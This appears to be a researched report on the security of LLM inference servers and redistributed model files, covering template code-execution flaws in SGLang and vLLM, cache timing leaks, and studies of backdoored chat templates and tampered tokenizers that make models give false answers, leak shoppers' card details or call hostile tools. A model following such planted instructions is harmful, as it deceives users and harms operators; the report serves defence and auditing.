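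The Hacker News also says that vLLM's developers fixed "the same attack surface" in late 2025, but vLLM's advisory, in GCVE's *GHSA-6FVQ-23CW-5628* (2025), describes a less severe flaw. A client could send a hostile template with a request and make the server unresponsive by consuming its processor time and memory. The advisory doesn't report that the template could run code on the host or read data. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* lists a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity.

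Red Hat attributes the vLLM flaw to a lack of validation and sandboxing. But Jinja2's sandbox would not have been enough, because it doesn't limit how long a template runs. Jinja's manual warns that a fairly small template can produce a very large amount of text, and advises developers to set limits on processor time and memory outside the sandbox.

A server that refused templates sent in the usual field would still have been vulnerable, because vLLM also accepted template options in a second field, which a client could use to replace the template. Version 0.11.0 fixed this, and the fix may include the filter on template options that disrupted Kimi K2's tool calls in that version.

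### One hostile file on SGLang

The SGLang flaw affected reranking, in which a model sorts documents by relevance to a query. A company might use this to pick the best five pages from its manuals before a chatbot answers a question. Some rerankers are language models that judge each document with a yes or no, and they need a prompt in the right format. According to SGLang's *Rerank Models*, the server can take that format from the chat template supplied with the model. The code that handled this template created an ordinary Jinja2 environment.

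CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published the case on 20 April 2026, after a report by the security researcher Stuart Beck. It describes an attack in which someone publishes a GGUF file with a hostile template, and an operator downloads it and loads it in SGLang. When a request reaches the reranking endpoint, the template's code runs with the same access to the machine as SGLang. The attacker may then be able to copy data, take over the host or move on to other computers on the network.

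In a sandbox, the same file would cause a security error at the first forbidden step, which would stop the attack. An operator who has used the file safely on one server therefore knows little about what it will do on another. CERT/CC recommended replacing the ordinary environment with the immutable sandbox.

Two endpoints of one server can differ in the same way. The Hacker News traces the flaw to the reranking endpoint's own code, and CERT/CC names no other endpoint as affected. An operator could therefore have loaded the malicious file and chatted with the model for months without running the attacker's code. If the operator added a document search that used the reranking endpoint, the first search could have given the attacker control of the machine, even though the server, its version and the model file had not changed.

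INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the vulnerability a score of 9.8. The US agency CISA, whose assessment is reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), rates the attack's technical impact as total and notes that a demonstration already existed on the day of publication. The score probably overstates the danger to a typical installation, since an attacker has to persuade the operator to load the file and the server has to receive a reranking request. An operator who regularly tries strangers' compressed models and offers reranking meets both conditions.

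CERT/CC got no response from SGLang's maintainers while coordinating the disclosure. Its note, last updated on 27 April, says that no patch was available. That is out of date, because SGLang's release notes for version 0.5.11 list a fix. They credit it to a first-time contributor with the account name ccullen-cert, who is probably Christopher Cullen, the author of the CERT/CC note.

Besides changing the template code, version 0.5.11 moves from PyTorch 2.9 to 2.11 and turns on a new version of speculative decoding, a technique in which the server drafts several tokens using little compute and then checks them with the full model. An operator who installs the release to regain containment should therefore repeat any refusal tests.

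Sandboxing templates blocks only one way for a model file or a request to run code on the host. GitLab lists several other SGLang flaws that allow code execution without a template. Many involve pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. Another is unsafe loading in the function that fetches a model's tokenizer, in versions up to 0.5.9. An operator who has checked only that SGLang sandboxes its templates can't assume that everything in an untrusted model package is safe.

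### What a sandbox lets through

Jinja's manual says that the sandbox "alone is not a solution for perfect security". It explains that Jinja only produces text, without accounting for what that text will do elsewhere. The manual gives the example of JavaScript that Jinja writes into a page and a web browser may then run. A language model creates a similar problem, because the text a chat template produces is the model's prompt.

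Suppose the pirate chatbot's template adds a sentence to every system message, telling the model to recommend a certain brand of rum. The sandbox allows this because the template is only joining two pieces of text, as every chat template does. No code runs on the host, but the model receives an instruction that neither the application nor the user wrote. The altered templates that Fogel and colleagues describe work this way, and they would have the same effect in a sandbox as in an ordinary environment.

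This limit matters more when the model can call tools. An instruction in the template might lead an assistant to delete a file with a tool that the application declared. That could harm the operator as much as code execution, and neither the sandbox nor a check of the tool's name would prevent it.

Some developers consider Jinja2's sandbox too permissive for a service with many users. Data Designer, an NVIDIA tool, has one mode based on that sandbox and a stricter one. Its documentation recommends the looser mode for people working on their own machines, and the strict mode where many users can submit templates to one engine. It calls templates in the second case "untrusted user programs". The strict mode restricts what a template can do to the engine, but it doesn't block ordinary text in the template.

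### Requests that delay or stop other requests

One user can disrupt the others even when a service keeps every template away from the host. The vLLM flaw of 2025 already had this effect, since a server that has run out of memory can't answer any requests. A related flaw followed within weeks. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025), vLLM used the template options in a request before checking them properly, so a single request could occupy the server for a long time and delay all the others.

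Even a well-formed request can take an unfair share of a server's resources. By default, a client can ask vLLM for up to 16,384 alternative answers to one prompt. vLLM's security guide suggests that operators of public services lower this limit to something like 64 or 128, because each answer needs its own memory and GPU time.

The guide also describes endpoints that control the whole server. One pauses generation, another cancels work in progress, and a third updates the model's weights for everyone. None of them requires the API key, even when the operator has set one. The key protects only endpoints under a few prefixes such as /v1, so vLLM requires it at /v1/rerank but not at /rerank, which does the same job.

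vLLM recommends placing a reverse proxy, a program that receives all outside traffic, in front of the server and letting through only the addresses that users need. In such a set-up, the proxy provides much of the isolation between customers. If the operator replaces it with one that forwards everything, every chat request still works as before, but any visitor who can reach the server may be able to pause it.

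### What response time can reveal

Prefix caching can also reveal what other users have sent, because the server produces the first token of its answer sooner when it has already processed the opening of the prompt.

Suppose two patients use a clinic's chatbot, and one asks about a particular illness. If the other sends the same words and the reply starts unusually quickly, somebody has probably asked that question recently. OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* reproduces an advisory in which security researchers found the timing difference in vLLM large enough to exploit. The attacker needs access to the same server and must guess the text, so the method works best on short or predictable wording.

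The researchers measured how well response times separate stored openings from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A copy of the advisory on GitHub gives 0.571 for a short opening and 0.99 for one of eight tokens. Its claim that an attacker can "reasonably distinguish" the two cases even at 0.571 is generous for a result so close to guessing. The 0.99 result is far more worrying, but it may not apply to every installation. obormot's *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* reports that vLLM stores calculations in blocks of 16 tokens, and an eight-token match would not fill one.

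OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) rates the leak at only 2.6 because an attack is complex and reveals limited information. That rating can't account for what a given service's prompts contain. According to NVIDIA, response times can expose other users' questions and details that an application adds to a prompt, including privileged data. Servers usually discard the stored calculations that have gone unused the longest, so what remains in the cache also hints at how recently someone sent a particular text.

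An operator who updates vLLM and changes nothing else may still have the leak. OSV lists the flaw as affecting versions before 0.9.0, but the fix appears to be an optional secret value, called a salt, that an application can attach to each request. The vLLM contributor dr75 proposed the salt in April 2025. vLLM identifies each stored block by a hash, a short code calculated from the block's contents, and mixes the salt into the hash of the first block. Two requests can then share calculations only if their salts match.

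Giving each user a separate salt makes the server do more work, because it has to process a shared system message once per user instead of once for everybody. An application can reduce this work by giving one salt to a group whose members trust each other. According to the vLLM proposal for this option, OpenAI limits sharing to a single organization. A company that moves from OpenAI's service to a vLLM server it shares with other companies would need salts to keep that boundary.

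NVIDIA suggests another remedy, putting a unique session identifier near the start of the prompt. Placing it at the very beginning prevents the server from reusing anything across sessions. Placing it after the system message is faster because the server can still reuse that message and keeps only the user's words separate, but an outsider could still test guesses about the system message.

SGLang operators can turn prefix caching off at start-up. SGLang's *Rerank Models* includes the setting in the launch command for one type of reranker. For llama.cpp, obormot describes reuse as something the operator enables, whereas Pape and colleagues found prefix caching on by default. They may be describing different forms of reuse. An operator can check whether two accounts share a cache on a particular installation by sending a long prompt from one test account and then the same prompt from another.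 If the second answer repeatedly starts much sooner, they do.

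## What can a redistributor change without touching the weights?

A redistributor can rewrite the chat template, which determines what the model reads, or the tokenizer's vocabulary, which determines what text its output tokens become. Researchers have shown that a small change to either can make a model with untouched weights give false answers or send a tool the wrong command. These changes don't attack the host, so a template sandbox doesn't stop them. The evidence that anyone has used them against real users is much weaker.

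### Why people download repackaged models

Many computers don't have enough memory for a model's full-precision weights. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) reports that the compressed GGUF versions volunteers make are 50% to 75% smaller. Someone with an ordinary laptop may therefore have to choose between several copies from strangers.

Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, from about 180,000 repositories. GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the compressed models there. The files contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates, so most redistributors evidently copy a template instead of writing one. Anyone who copies an altered template passes the alteration on.

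Users have little information when they choose a copy of a model. According to Ariel Fogel, they assume that a model with thousands of downloads is safe because so many others use it, but those others may have relied on the same download count. The model's page may also display documentation copied from the original developer and a clean security scan result. In a talk abstract published by the software security nonprofit OWASP (2026), Fogel and Omer Hofman argue that Hugging Face "launders trust" in this way.

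Reading the template on the model's page may not help either. A repository often holds one model at several levels of compression, and each file has its own template. Fogel found in 2025 that the page displayed only the first file's template, so a user could check that template and then download a file with a different one.

### Altered templates in 18 models

Fogel and colleagues altered the templates of 18 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the altered template gave the model a hidden instruction to answer wrongly but plausibly.

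Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions: the original template with and without the phrase, and the altered template with and without it. The original template with the phrase shows whether the phrase does any harm by itself, and the altered template without the phrase shows whether someone testing the altered model with ordinary questions would notice anything.

Average accuracy fell from 0.896 to 0.148 when the altered template and the phrase were both present. With only one of them, it changed by 0.017 on average. Without the phrase, the altered template produces the same prompt as the original, so any change in accuracy there must have another cause, such as rounding.

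Larger models generally followed the hidden instruction more closely. Accuracy fell to 0.192 for Llama 3.2 1B, 0.072 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.002 for Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen3 4B was the most resistant, with an accuracy of 0.676. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models better at following instructions are easier to misuse this way, though they don't claim to have established the cause.

The false answers were as fluent as the true ones, so a reader who didn't already know the answer would have no reason to doubt them. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, a model with the original template correctly answered the priesthood. With the hidden instruction, it answered that he wanted his son to become a medical doctor.

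In another test, the hidden instruction told the models to include a web address chosen by the researchers. The models did so in about 90% of answers when told to show the address openly, and in 81% and 67% when told to use two less visible forms. The address never appeared in the other three conditions. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of nine models, reports success rates of up to 100% with altered templates.

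### The same fault on four servers

Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three of the models on four inference servers. The table gives the percentage of factual questions the models answered correctly with the altered template and the phrase. With the original template and no phrase, they scored between 85% and 96% on every server.

| Server | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
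| llama.cpp | 7.2 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| Ollama | 7.6 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| vLLM | 4.4 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| SGLang | 2.4 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

On average, results on the other servers were within 5% of those on llama.cpp. Individual results varied more in the web-address test, where Llama 3.1 8B included the address in 58% of answers on llama.cpp and 67% on vLLM, but the attack worked on every server.

The template is part of the package, so an operator who suspects a model and moves it to another server moves the fault too. The move helps only if the new server ignores the packaged template and uses its own. Fogel says servers often do this for plain chat models. Models that call tools or write out their reasoning are at greater risk because they tend to need the special template that comes with them.

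Comparing a model's refusals on vLLM and SGLang can't expose an altered template, since both servers would run it. If the model refuses the same requests on both, an operator can reasonably conclude only that neither server has interfered.

### What happens when the model can act

An agent with tools can do harm directly, without anyone having to believe a false answer. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 episodes on two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, in which a model uses tools for tasks such as banking and booking travel. The altered template contained instructions to take an extra action or to prefer a hostile tool. The table gives the attack success rate as a percentage.

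| Model | AgentDojo, altered template and phrase | Agent Security Bench, altered template and phrase | Agent Security Bench, original template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 60.9 | 83.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 68.9 | 33.5 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2 | 15.8 | 6.2 |

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded at most 0.8% of the time unless both the altered template and the phrase were present. GPT-OSS 20B chose the hostile tool in 17.2% of episodes even with a clean template (last column), so only about half of its 33.5% rate is due to the alteration. Qwen3 8B was the most resistant, but it rarely refused the hidden instruction. In most failed attacks on AgentDojo, it either reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of space before it acted.

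The benchmarks' defences against prompt injection did little. Most such defences try to stop the model from following instructions in a document, a web page or a tool's description, but an instruction from the template arrives in the system message, which the model is meant to follow. On Agent Security Bench, two defences reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral 8B from 83.0% only to 82.0% and 78.7%. A third reduced it to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

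The researchers also gave an altered model to an agent that shops through a web browser. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials without a checkout, it sent nothing. The shop was a mock-up and the card was fake. Seven trials are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but they show that the attack can work in unmodified agent software.

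### An altered tokenizer

A redistributor can also change the output by editing the vocabulary that turns the model's token numbers back into text. If they changed the entry for "Ahoy" to "Goodbye", the pirate chatbot would calculate the same token number as before, but its user would read "Goodbye".

Divyanshu (2026), who works for HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, demonstrates more serious versions of this on Microsoft's Phi-4 in *Tokenizer Tampering*. Each of the three demonstrations required changing only one vocabulary entry. The first sent web links through a computer that the attacker controlled. The second turned a harmless command into one that deleted a file. The third added an extra call to every tool call the model made. The extra call could send passwords and access keys to the attacker while the user's request went through normally.

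These changes can get past limits on which tools an agent may use. An application that checks function names will stop calls to undeclared tools, but the added call used a command tool the agent was allowed to run. To catch it, the application would have to inspect the command itself. Safety training doesn't help either, because the model didn't choose the harmful text and so couldn't refuse to produce it.

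An altered vocabulary entry takes effect whenever the model uses that token, whereas the altered templates took effect only when a certain phrase appeared. Tampering with a common token should therefore be easier to notice in ordinary use. Divyanshu shows that these attacks are possible but reports no user trials or success rates, so the demonstrations don't show how long the tampering would go unnoticed.

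The same kind of tokenizer change works in GGUF and in two other common formats, SafeTensors and ONNX. It also survives fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to adapt a model, because fine-tuning changes the weights but normally keeps the tokenizer's vocabulary.

### An entry that is harmless until somebody moves it

Developers who build a model from parts of others may need to move vocabulary entries, or tokens, from one model (the donor) to another (the recipient). This is called tokenizer transplant. Copying a token's text is not enough, because a model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, and one model's embeddings are meaningless in another.

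Common tools get around this by using tokens that both models have. Suppose only the donor has a token for "helicopter". The tool approximates the donor's embedding for "helicopter" with a mixture of shared tokens, perhaps "aircraft" and "blade". It then combines the recipient's embeddings for those tokens in the same proportions.

*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining the embeddings of shared tokens in the same proportions can produce very different results in the donor and the recipient. If two shared tokens have almost identical embeddings in the donor, subtracting one from the other gives a vector close to zero. In the recipient, those embeddings may be far apart, so the same subtraction gives a large vector. An attacker can use this difference to add a vocabulary entry that the donor almost never outputs but the recipient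 outputs constantly. The new entry does add one row to the donor's weights, but all the existing weights stay the same.

Liu and colleagues first tested all 20 donor and recipient pairs among five small models. In 10 pairs, the recipient produced the planted token in at least half of its answers to one or more sets of prompts, while the donor produced it in no more than 5%. In the other 10, the attack was weaker or failed.

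Liu and colleagues then used Gemma 2 2B as the donor for 13 recipients from five model families. The planted token appeared in over 99% of answers on average for eight recipients, and in over 68% for ten. The donor itself produced the token in at most 3% of answers. Each recipient needed an entry made for it, so an attacker would have to guess which models people will combine with the donor. Liu and colleagues expect that one donor could carry entries for many popular recipients, but in this experiment each altered donor had only one.

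The attacker chooses what text the planted token stands for, and the harm depends on that text and on how often the token appears. One recipient model only repeated the token, which makes a model useless but is easy to notice. In another, the token made up 9.4% of the output and the answers remained readable. If the text were an insult, users would think the model had insulted them.

Fine-tuning the recipients suppressed the token mainly on prompts that resembled the new training data. On unrelated encyclopedia text, the token still appeared in over 87% of outputs. A scanner that looks for suspicious tokens missed the planted entry in all 20 pairs. The donor behaved normally, so testing it beforehand wouldn't have helped, and a developer has to test the combined model.

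### How common is tampering?

The attacks described so far are demonstrations by researchers. Surveys of public GGUF files have found very little that looks like a real attack, though they cover only chat templates, not altered vocabularies.

The earliest of these surveys, Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024), came after the code-execution flaw in llama-cpp-python became public. It covered over 116,000 models, about 46,000 of which had a chat template, and found one dangerous model, which a security researcher had made to demonstrate the flaw. The survey looked only for templates that run code on the host, so it would have missed hidden instructions.

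In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson, who works for Splunk, looked for altered instructions in about 156,000 models that Hugging Face listed in January 2026. The survey compared the template on a model's page with the one inside the file and found ordinary explanations for the differences, such as support for another server. Hodgkinson calls template tampering "a plausible but currently unexploited risk".

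That conclusion rests on about 50 templates left after software removed duplicates and "structural noise". *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports around 2,600 distinct templates for the same month. The two counts may use different definitions of "distinct", but the gap is a reason for caution. An altered template may differ from the original by only a few lines, so a method that groups similar templates could group the two together.

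A later audit, *Canary*, did find suspicious templates. It covered about 185,000 models and more than 130,000 templates, and flagged 24. Twenty contained code that could attack the host through a vulnerable program. The other four were designed to change the model's answers, and one of those added a link to the conversation and told the model not to mention it. That template came from a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment. The audit's web page reports "24 malicious templates" and no false positives, but it also describes the findings as prompts for review, not verdicts.

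| Survey | Models | What it looked for | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, May 2024 | Over 116,000 | Code execution | One researcher's demonstration |
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | About 156,000 | Altered instructions | Nothing malicious |
| *Canary*, 2026 | About 185,000 | Both | 20 templates with code, 4 with altered instructions |

Even if all four templates with altered instructions were malicious, the rate would be about one in 32,500. None of the surveys reports a victim. But they cover only public files on Hugging Face, and a company's private collection may also contain altered copies, either made by an employee or downloaded from a public site.

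Several of these authors have a commercial interest in the risks they describe. Pillar Security, where Fogel works, offers a product that detects malicious GGUF files, and HiddenLayer has a similar interest in tokenizers. This is a reason to discount phrases such as "massive attack surface", and Fogel's 2026 article itself treats the number of altered templates in circulation as an open question. The commercial interest doesn't make their experiments wrong, and Fogel and colleagues have published their code and results for others to check.

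### Comparing a file with the original

Templates are readable text, so an operator can compare a downloaded one with the original developer's. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and displays any lines that differ. An added condition that examines the user's message would stand out among those lines.

The operator has to extract the template from the exact file that the server will load, because Hugging Face's interface may return a different one. According to *Chat Template Editor*, an online tool that relies on this interface, the interface returns the default template from an arbitrary GGUF file in the repository.

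Many differences between a redistributed chat template and the original are innocent. vLLM ships edited templates, and companies add their own system prompts. In June 2026, a reply in the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* attributed one mismatch to the way Hugging Face supplies templates to Ollama. The person who had compressed the model had probably changed nothing. Fogel and colleagues conclude that comparing templates with the originals would raise too many false alarms to be practical at scale.

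They may be too pessimistic. An operator who runs three models has at most three lists of differences to read. A platform would have more work, but reviewing 3,130 templates at ten minutes each would take about 520 hours, and afterwards it would only have to review new ones. Fogel (2025) recommends lists of approved templates for production use.

An operator can skip the template comparison by using the original developer's template instead of the packaged one. vLLM has a setting for this, and so does LM Studio, a desktop program for running local models, according to LM Studio's *Beta Releases* (2026). This removes any hidden instruction in the packaged template but doesn't fix an altered vocabulary. To detect that, the operator still has to compare the vocabulary with the original, which should raise fewer false alarms than comparing templates because redistributors have less reason to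 edit the vocabulary.

Replacing a template can also remove a protection. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that mark the user's words as untrusted and remove imitation role markers from them. Together with a safety-oriented system prompt, these templates raised the average refusal rate on jailbreak prompts from about 61% to 73% across seven models. If a redistributor had added such a template and an operator restored the original to improve security, the model would probably refuse jailbreak prompts less often.

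### Scanning for suspicious patterns

A scanner can check a template without the original by looking for features that are rare in legitimate templates, such as a check for particular words in the user's message followed by a new system instruction. Fogel and colleagues say that rules like these would have caught the two altered GGUF files they consider. But they designed both the rules and the attack, so this is little evidence of how well the rules would catch someone else's attack. They acknowledge that an attacker who expects a scan can disguise the pattern.

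More flexible methods may do better, but the published evidence is not encouraging. When Wang and colleagues asked a language model to identify malicious templates, it detected only a small fraction of the altered ones. In November 2026, Fogel and Hofman announced a scanner that adds a classifier trained on a large collection of templates, but their abstract gives no error rates for it.

False alarms are a serious problem because real cases are rare. If a scanner wrongly flagged one harmless template in 1,000, it would raise about 130 false alarms among the 130,000 templates in the *Canary* audit while finding at most four with altered instructions. Hugging Face's 2024 survey had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its search for suspicious text flagged about 70 models, but closer inspection found no threat beyond the one researcher's demonstration.

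Some template scanners look for code that attacks the host. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* describes a rule for templates in GGUF files and recommends loading such models in a sandbox. A sandbox helps against that code, but not against hidden instructions.

### What Hugging Face and LM Studio have done

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. They published a screenshot showing that the completed security scan of one, a version of Phi-4, raised no flag. The scanners missed the template because they look for malware, unsafe file formats and similar dangers, and it contained only ordinary template language.

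The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, the company replied that the issue was how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that it planned no immediate change. LM Studio received a report on 20 June and answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download and trusting the right ones.

Neither company appears to have added a check since. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the site scans every file whenever someone changes a repository. The documentation's security menu also lists scans for pickle files, scans for leaked passwords, and two scanners from outside companies, but nothing for the behaviour of templates. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog designed one of the outside scanners to reduce false positives, because code in a model file is not always malicious. In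 November 2026, Fogel and Hofman still described the template as the one component that none of the scans checks.

LM Studio's *Changelog* (2026) covers the company's newer program, Bionic, from September to late November. It mentions a fix to how Bionic reads one model family's templates, but no feature that warns about altered templates or compares a template with the original.

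## Can conformance tests detect a lost property?

OpenAI and Moonshot AI have published conformance tests for their open-weight models, and hosting companies use Moonshot's to check their servers. The tests have exposed faults that produced no error message, but they mainly check accuracy and tool calls. A server can pass them even if the model refuses fewer harmful requests than before, or if markers that a user types are converted into control tokens.

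### OpenAI's test for gpt-oss

Shortly after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared the services that hosted it. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the results on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that the model attempted 32 times on each host. The median score was 93.3% on six hosts, 83.3% on Amazon, 80.0% on Microsoft Azure and 36.7% on CompactifAI.

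CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium effort and no error. Azure fixed this within days, and its score rose to 93.3%. Amazon's was 80.0% in the updated results. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that Amazon's service had also trailed the best host by 6.3 points on GPQA Diamond, though its scores later improved.

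Willison argued that a conformance suite would help customers enormously, but that a list of fixed answers wouldn't work because models don't always give the same output. OpenAI's test avoids this problem by checking tool calls instead of wording. It sends requests that need a tool, then checks whether the model called the right one and whether the response has the right structure (Kundel, 2025, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*).

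To pass, a server must produce no invalid requests and score over 90% on both pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share on which it succeeds every time. Pass^k is much better at exposing an intermittent fault, because a model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts but has only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five.

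Kundel calls this a "smoke test", a quick check for major faults. Azure's server might well have passed it, since a model can call a weather function without much reasoning. For a fuller check, OpenAI supplies the programs it used to run AIME, GPQA and HealthBench (a set of health questions), so that operators can compare their scores with the published ones.

Hosts serving the same model still differ in accuracy. On 4 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that gives each host's accuracy as a percentage of the score from a reference copy of the official weights. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists compression, sampling defaults, token limits and prompt parsers among the possible causes of differences. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks itself, considers bugs and instabilities at hosting providers the biggest source of errors in evaluations.

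### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot released a larger suite, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its model Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It has six stages, and a server must pass the parameter checks before the other stages begin. The table includes Kimi's published scores for Moonshot's own service.

| Stage | What it checks | Moonshot's score |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | The server enforces the required limits on temperature, top-p and other settings. | |
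| OCRBench | The model can read text in images. This is a five-minute first check. | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | The server prepares varied images correctly. | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Long answers stay accurate. Faults in caching or compression may not show in short ones. | 98.4 |
| K2VV ToolCall | The model calls tools when it should, and the calls fit the schema. | |
| SWE-Bench | The model can complete programming tasks as an agent. | |

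A full run took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. Outsiders can't repeat all of it, because the SWE-Bench stage depends on a sandbox that Moonshot has not released.

The tool-call stage uses the F1 score and schema accuracy that vLLM's engineer measured for Kimi K2. F1 depends only on whether the model called a tool when Moonshot's service did. If the service called a weather function and the host's model called a function that deletes files, F1 counts this as agreement. Schema accuracy would expose the mistake only if the application had not declared the deletion function.

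Moonshot AI's own service, the reference, also varies between runs. When Moonshot tested it several times with Kimi K2 Thinking, the F1 score averaged only 76%, so it accepts 73% from other hosts. That threshold is enough to detect large faults. In the same test, the host Chutes scored 68.10% and made 3,657 tool calls, compared with 1,958 on Moonshot's service. But a small change in when the model calls tools could easily go unnoticed.

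Moonshot AI promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but the announcement gives results only for its own service. The tables in its older repository, which now directs readers to the new verifier, date from 15 November 2025. They cover neither K2.6 nor Kimi K3, so a customer can't use them to choose a host for a current model.

The suite has grown since April. The cloud company DigitalOcean ran it on Kimi K3 in July 2026 and got 30 failures, 26 of them from one missing feature. Kimi K3 lets an application add tools during a conversation by attaching them to a system message. DigitalOcean's software accepted these messages and passed them to vLLM, which ignored the added tools. The application got no error, but the model could not call the tools.

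DigitalOcean also had malformed tool calls, and considered forcing the model to call a tool in every request. This would have raised the score, because the model was supposed to call a tool in every test case. The company rejected the idea because the model would have made unnecessary calls in real conversations. A less careful host could have passed the test this way while making its service worse.

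### Do any of the suites test refusal or text separation?

Neither OpenAI's compatibility test nor the published stages of Moonshot's verifier include a refusal test, and neither suite checks whether a user's text can become a control token. A server could pass both after an update that halved the model's refusal rate.

These tests cover tool limits better than the other security properties because schema accuracy falls when a model calls an undeclared tool. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Variance*, in August 2025 the company began checking that every tool call passing through its service is valid JSON, uses a tool declared in the request and has arguments that fit the schema. It then compares hosts of the same model.

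NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) comes close to testing text separation. It includes requests in which a tool's argument contains text that looks like a marker, and that text should reach the application unchanged. GLM 5.1, MiniMax 2.7 and Gemma 4 31B all failed on the newest development version at the time. With Gemma, the server cut off a database command before the marker-like text. If the missing part were the condition that limits a deletion to one customer, the shortened command could delete every customer's records.

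This probe checks the tool call that the server returns, so a pass doesn't establish that the tokenizer treats typed markers as ordinary text. To establish that, an operator has to inspect the token IDs that go into the model.

### Comparing text and token numbers exactly

Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* attributes most quality faults to the code that formats prompts, tokenizes them and parses the output, rather than to compression. This code does no random sampling, so the same input should always give the same result. An operator can run the same conversations through the old and new set-ups and compare the finished text and the token numbers. A single mismatch proves that something changed, so the operator needs neither statistics nor a judgement about the answer.

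Whether a conformance test detects a lost property depends on which conversations the operator includes. Any conversation would have exposed the missing assistant marker that disrupted Kimi K2 on vLLM, but a loss of text separation appears only if one of the messages contains a marker. The set should also include empty messages, conversations without a system message and conversations with earlier tool calls, since templates often treat these differently.

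Baseten replaced the tokenizer for Kimi K3 with its own, which it reports is up to 18 times as fast as tiktoken on long inputs. A replacement tokenizer could produce the same token IDs for all ordinary text and still lack the error that tiktoken raises for typed markers. Baseten's article doesn't mention a test with markers.

Customers of a hosted service usually can't see the finished text or the token numbers, but many services report how many tokens a prompt contained. Moonshot's tests for Kimi K3 check this count exactly. DigitalOcean found that its service was adding 67 to 70 tokens to prompts as internal system messages, and traced the problem to how it passed on a reasoning setting. After the fix, DigitalOcean kept three extra tokens because they open the model's reply, and the model doesn't respond properly without them.

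A matching token count is weaker evidence than matching numbers. Replacing one word in a system prompt with another of the same token length would leave the count unchanged. Even matching numbers show only that two implementations agree, and the reference may be wrong. DigitalOcean reports that Moonshot's reference implementation contained the same bug DigitalOcean had found in its own code.

Exact comparison works less well on the model's answers, because rounding differences can make two correct servers give different answers. Random sampling adds further differences, but a verifier can remove these if it knows the seed, the number that determines the server's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) proposes verification based on a shared seed. This method requires the host to use the agreed seed, so a customer can't use it on every service.

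### Comparing outputs statistically

If answers to the same prompt vary, an auditor can collect many from two servers and test whether both give each possible answer with the same probability. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for hosted models. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the weights, then measures how similar the two sets of answers are.

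The best method tested counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. Suppose two reference answers agree at 30% of positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a reference answer and a service answer also agree at 30%, the distance between the distributions is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. If they agree at only 20%, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.20. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates the distance to see how large it could be by chance.

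With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test detected known changes such as compression and watermarking with a median power of 77.4%, where power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models for less than $1 each and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Some were further from the official model than a different model would have been.

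The test can also detect a change unrelated to the subject of its prompts. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further on computer code, then had it continue passages from Wikipedia, and the test detected the change more than half the time. An auditor may therefore be able to tell from harmless prompts that a model has changed, but not whether it refuses fewer requests.

A provider that recognizes an audit can give the auditor better service than it gives other customers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to make audits harder to recognize by asking ordinary questions, each only once. For each question, the auditor generates about 100 answers on a reference copy and calculates where the service's answer ranks among them. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answer is as likely to rank 5th as 95th. Too many answers near one end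 suggest a change.

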